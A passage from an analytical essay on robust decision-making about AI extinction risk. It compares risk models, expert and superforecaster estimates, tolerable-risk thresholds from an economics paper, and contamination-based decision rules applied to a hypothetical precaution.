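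After many runs, the results form a single distribution that gives each expert equal weight. It shows how widely the total could vary, but a decision based on expected loss uses only its mean. Murray and colleagues mention methods that would keep a range instead, including Dempster–Shafer theory, but do not use them because the calculations can be demanding. They use Bayesian networks, diagrams of how events depend on one another, with a probability for each link.

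Their networks leave out one device that would have done some of the work of a contamination set. A modeler can add a "leak" to a network, which is the probability that the harm happens by a route the model does not include. If the model gives a harm a probability p and the leak is λ, the total is

1 − (1 − λ)(1 − p) = (1 − λ)p + λ

This is the formula for the upper probability under contamination, with λ in place of ε. A leak of 3% raises a modeled probability of 2% to 4.9%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they may have missed some routes. They also warn that their ranges cover uncertainty about averages, not the full spread of outcomes, so the model probably understates risks that come mostly from rare, enormous losses.

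Checking such a model is difficult. In one test, the researchers altered three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can catch planted errors in a familiar field, but the test involved only one expert, and there is far more data on cyberattacks than on extinction.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Participants thought that many current models may give only lower bounds on risk, because they cover only a few of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can help compare safety measures, but a regulator needs an upper bound to confirm that a risk is below some limit. Most models also assume that their quantities are independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection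 too. Modeling these dependencies quickly becomes unmanageable as quantities are added, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten quantities form 45.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. They suggest averaging the results, as weather forecasters do, and examining where the models disagree. The average can support a decision if the analyst is willing to weight the models, and the highest and lowest results show whether the weights matter.

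### One distribution or a range

The choice between averaging and bounding has a large effect when a catastrophe requires several steps. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a grantmaker called the Future Fund, surveyed 42 people about six steps toward a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Their direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23%. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 19%. The essay instead puts a distribution on each step's probability, combines the distributions, and reports a "best estimate" of 1.6%.

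For a simpler example, suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The combined risk is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with a median of 9% and a mean of 25%. It is low in three of the four cases because it is high only if both steps are likely.

The essay is right that a typical world may be much safer than the average, and this matters to someone who can find out which world we are in before acting. But someone who must decide now and wants to minimize expected loss should use the mean. If the steps are independent, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, which is 19% for this survey. So the 1.6% seems to describe a typical world and is not the probability to compare with a decision threshold.

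The mean depends on how the steps are connected. If the same unknown fact determines both steps in the example, the total is either 1% or 81%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. The range is 1% to 81% in both cases. An analyst can therefore calculate the range without knowing how the steps are connected, but such a range is usually too wide to settle a decision.

### How much risk a planner would tolerate

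Whichever number a model produces, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. US aviation guidance requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers model the risks and regulators compare the results with thresholds that society has chosen beforehand. The paper leaves the choice of thresholds to policymakers.

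Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate one possible threshold. They imagine a planner who wants the greatest welfare for humanity and must decide whether to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. Without it, consumption grows at 1.75% a year. With it, humanity either dies out immediately, with probability p, or enjoys growth of 30% a year. If W0 is the value of the future without the AI and W1 its value when the AI works well, the planner is indifferent when (1 − p)W1 = W0, so the highest tolerable risk is

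p = 1 − W0/W1

The answer depends mainly on how much people gain from becoming richer. The value of consuming C, measured in multiples of a subsistence level, is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where θ measures risk aversion. When θ is 1, this becomes the logarithm of C, which has no upper limit. When θ is 1.5, the value can never exceed 2, so even enormous growth adds little. In the baseline case, with θ = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. With logarithmic value, the limit is 45%, and with θ = 2 it is about 0.001%.

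These limits also depend on how far above subsistence people are now. The published figures match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, subsistence would then be one dollar a year, which is far too low. It means that at θ = 1.5 people already have more than 99% of the highest possible value, so growth has almost nothing left to offer them. If people now consume 100 times the subsistence level, the same formulas give much higher limits:

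| Risk aversion θ | Highest tolerable risk, as published | If people consume 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that, in nearly all cases with realistic risk aversion, the planner would build such an AI only if it were almost completely safe. That conclusion seems less secure than they suggest, because it depends heavily on an assumption about subsistence that they do not vary. Their other results may be less sensitive to it. With logarithmic value, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and would still give up about 77% if people consume 100 times subsistence.

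The model also leaves out AI's effect on other threats to humanity. Growiec and Prettner note that AI might reduce these threats, which would make building it more attractive, or increase them, for example by helping to design pathogens. They expect the risk from AI itself to be much larger than any reduction in other threats.

### A decision with a threshold of 1%

None of these works calculates how wrong an elicited probability of extinction would have to be to change a decision, but this is easy to do with the break-even formulas. Suppose a precaution has a loss of 1 and fully prevents an extinction with a loss of 100. The decision threshold is then 1%, a round number chosen for illustration that is well within the range of limits above.

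At the AI experts' median of 3%, declining the precaution has an expected loss of 3, so taking it is better. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, declining has an expected loss of 0.38 and is better. The break-even sizes are:

| Set | From 3% | From 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.020 | 0.0062 |
| Contamination | 0.67 | 0.0062 |
| Deletion | 0.020 | 0.62 |
| Density ratio (factor on the odds) | 3.1 | 2.6 |

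The case for the precaution looks very secure under contamination, where the figure is 0.67. Even if half of the true values fall outside the experts' 90% ranges, which earlier gave a tolerance of 0.44, the lowest probability is still 1.7%. But if the experts exaggerate the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, the total variation and deletion figures are the relevant ones, and by those the case fails if the 3% is only two percentage points too high.

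Whether a measured error would change a decision can depend on whether the analyst applies it in percentage points or as a factor on the odds. The layout of the Olympic medals form produced an error of 2.7 percentage points, and an error of that size would reverse either choice about AI. The same error changed the odds by a factor of only 1.4, which would reverse neither. The factor seems more realistic for small probabilities, since an estimate of 0.38% cannot be 2.7 points too high. So errors of this kind probably leave both choices unchanged.

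Disagreement among experts is a more serious problem. The odds implied by the two groups' medians differ by a factor of 8.1, and the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranges from 0.25% to 12%, which spans the threshold. If either group's median could be as wrong as the other group thinks it is, neither median is reliable enough to be the sole basis for the choice.

An analyst can still decide by weighting the two groups' estimates. The average exceeds 1% once the AI experts have a weight of more than 24%, so to decline the precaution, the analyst has to trust the superforecasters at least three times as much as the AI experts. Their records on short-range questions do not justify that, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the AI experts did better on AI progress. Equal weights give 1.7%, which favors the precaution. Gamma-minimax and minimax regret also select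 it if the set of priors runs from 0.38% to 3%, because wrongly declining could add an expected loss of 2, while wrongly taking the precaution could add only 0.62.

This result holds only for the assumed losses. If the precaution removed half of the risk, the threshold would be 2%, and equal weights would lead to declining it. At a threshold of 0.28%, the precaution is worth taking under both medians, and at 6.2% it is worth taking under neither. Uncertainty about the threshold can therefore matter more than the disagreement between the two groups. The comparison is rough, because Growiec and Prettner's limits apply to immediate extinction once an AI takes control, while the tournament's medians cover extinction by 2100 and allow for the chance that nobody builds such an AI.

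### Imagined catastrophes

When the contaminating distribution q is arbitrary, a tolerance of 0.05 gives every event an upper probability of at least 5%, even if the expert considers it impossible. If someone imagined that a new telescope would provoke hostile aliens to destroy the Earth, gamma-minimax would favor spending up to 5% of the value of everything on Earth to stop the telescope. At Lohn's illustrative reliability of 30%, the plausibility of the alien attack would be at least 70%. If the method treats AI and the telescope alike, it gives no special reason to worry about AI.

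Part of the problem comes from judging each precaution separately. Suppose there are ten imagined catastrophes, at most one of which can happen. Each has a loss of 100 and an elicited probability of zero, and a precaution with a loss of 1 prevents it. Judged alone, each precaution looks worthwhile, because declining it has a maximum expected loss of 5. But the ten catastrophes cannot all have their upper probability of 5% at once, because the total contamination is only 5%. Declining all ten precautions therefore has a maximum expected loss of 5, while taking all ten has a loss of 10, so an analyst who applies gamma-minimax to them together declines them all.

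This does not help with a single imagined catastrophe, or with a short list. The analyst also has to restrict the contamination by asking how likely the harm would be if the expert were wrong. If the alien attack would then have a probability of at most one in a million, its upper probability at a tolerance of 0.05 is 0.000005%. For AI, a quarter of the tournament's experts gave a probability of 12% or more. With a cap of 12% and the same tolerance, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% can rise to 0.96%, just below the threshold.

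Choosing a cap still requires judgment, but people can use evidence to argue about it. Informed people have studied the risk from AI and consider it substantial, and nobody has given comparable reasons to fear the telescope. Density-ratio sets also avoid the problem, because they keep tiny probabilities tiny. But they require the expert's estimate to be roughly right, so they offer little protection against a danger the expert has overlooked.

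The precaution could also cause a large loss. A pause in AI development might let less careful developers take the lead, or delay technology that would have prevented a pandemic. Suppose the elicited prior assigns zero probability to the precaution causing a loss of 100, but the contamination allows it. At a tolerance of 0.05 and an elicited risk of 0.38%, the largest expected loss is 5.4 from declining the precaution and 6 from taking it. At an elicited risk of 3%, it is 7.9 from declining and 6 from taking it. Gamma-minimax now leads to the same choices as plain Bayes because the two actions have almost the same worst loss.

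The possibility of a backfire also changes the break-even tolerance. From 3%, contamination had to reach 0.67 to reverse the choice, but that assumed the precaution could do no harm beyond its cost. If q can put all its probability on a backfire, taking the precaution stops being best when

(1 − ε)(1 − 3) + ε × 101 = 0

which gives ε = 0.019. The case for the precaution is then about as fragile under contamination as under total variation. How much weight a backfire deserves depends on the precaution: testing an AI before its release is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a ban that only some countries obey.
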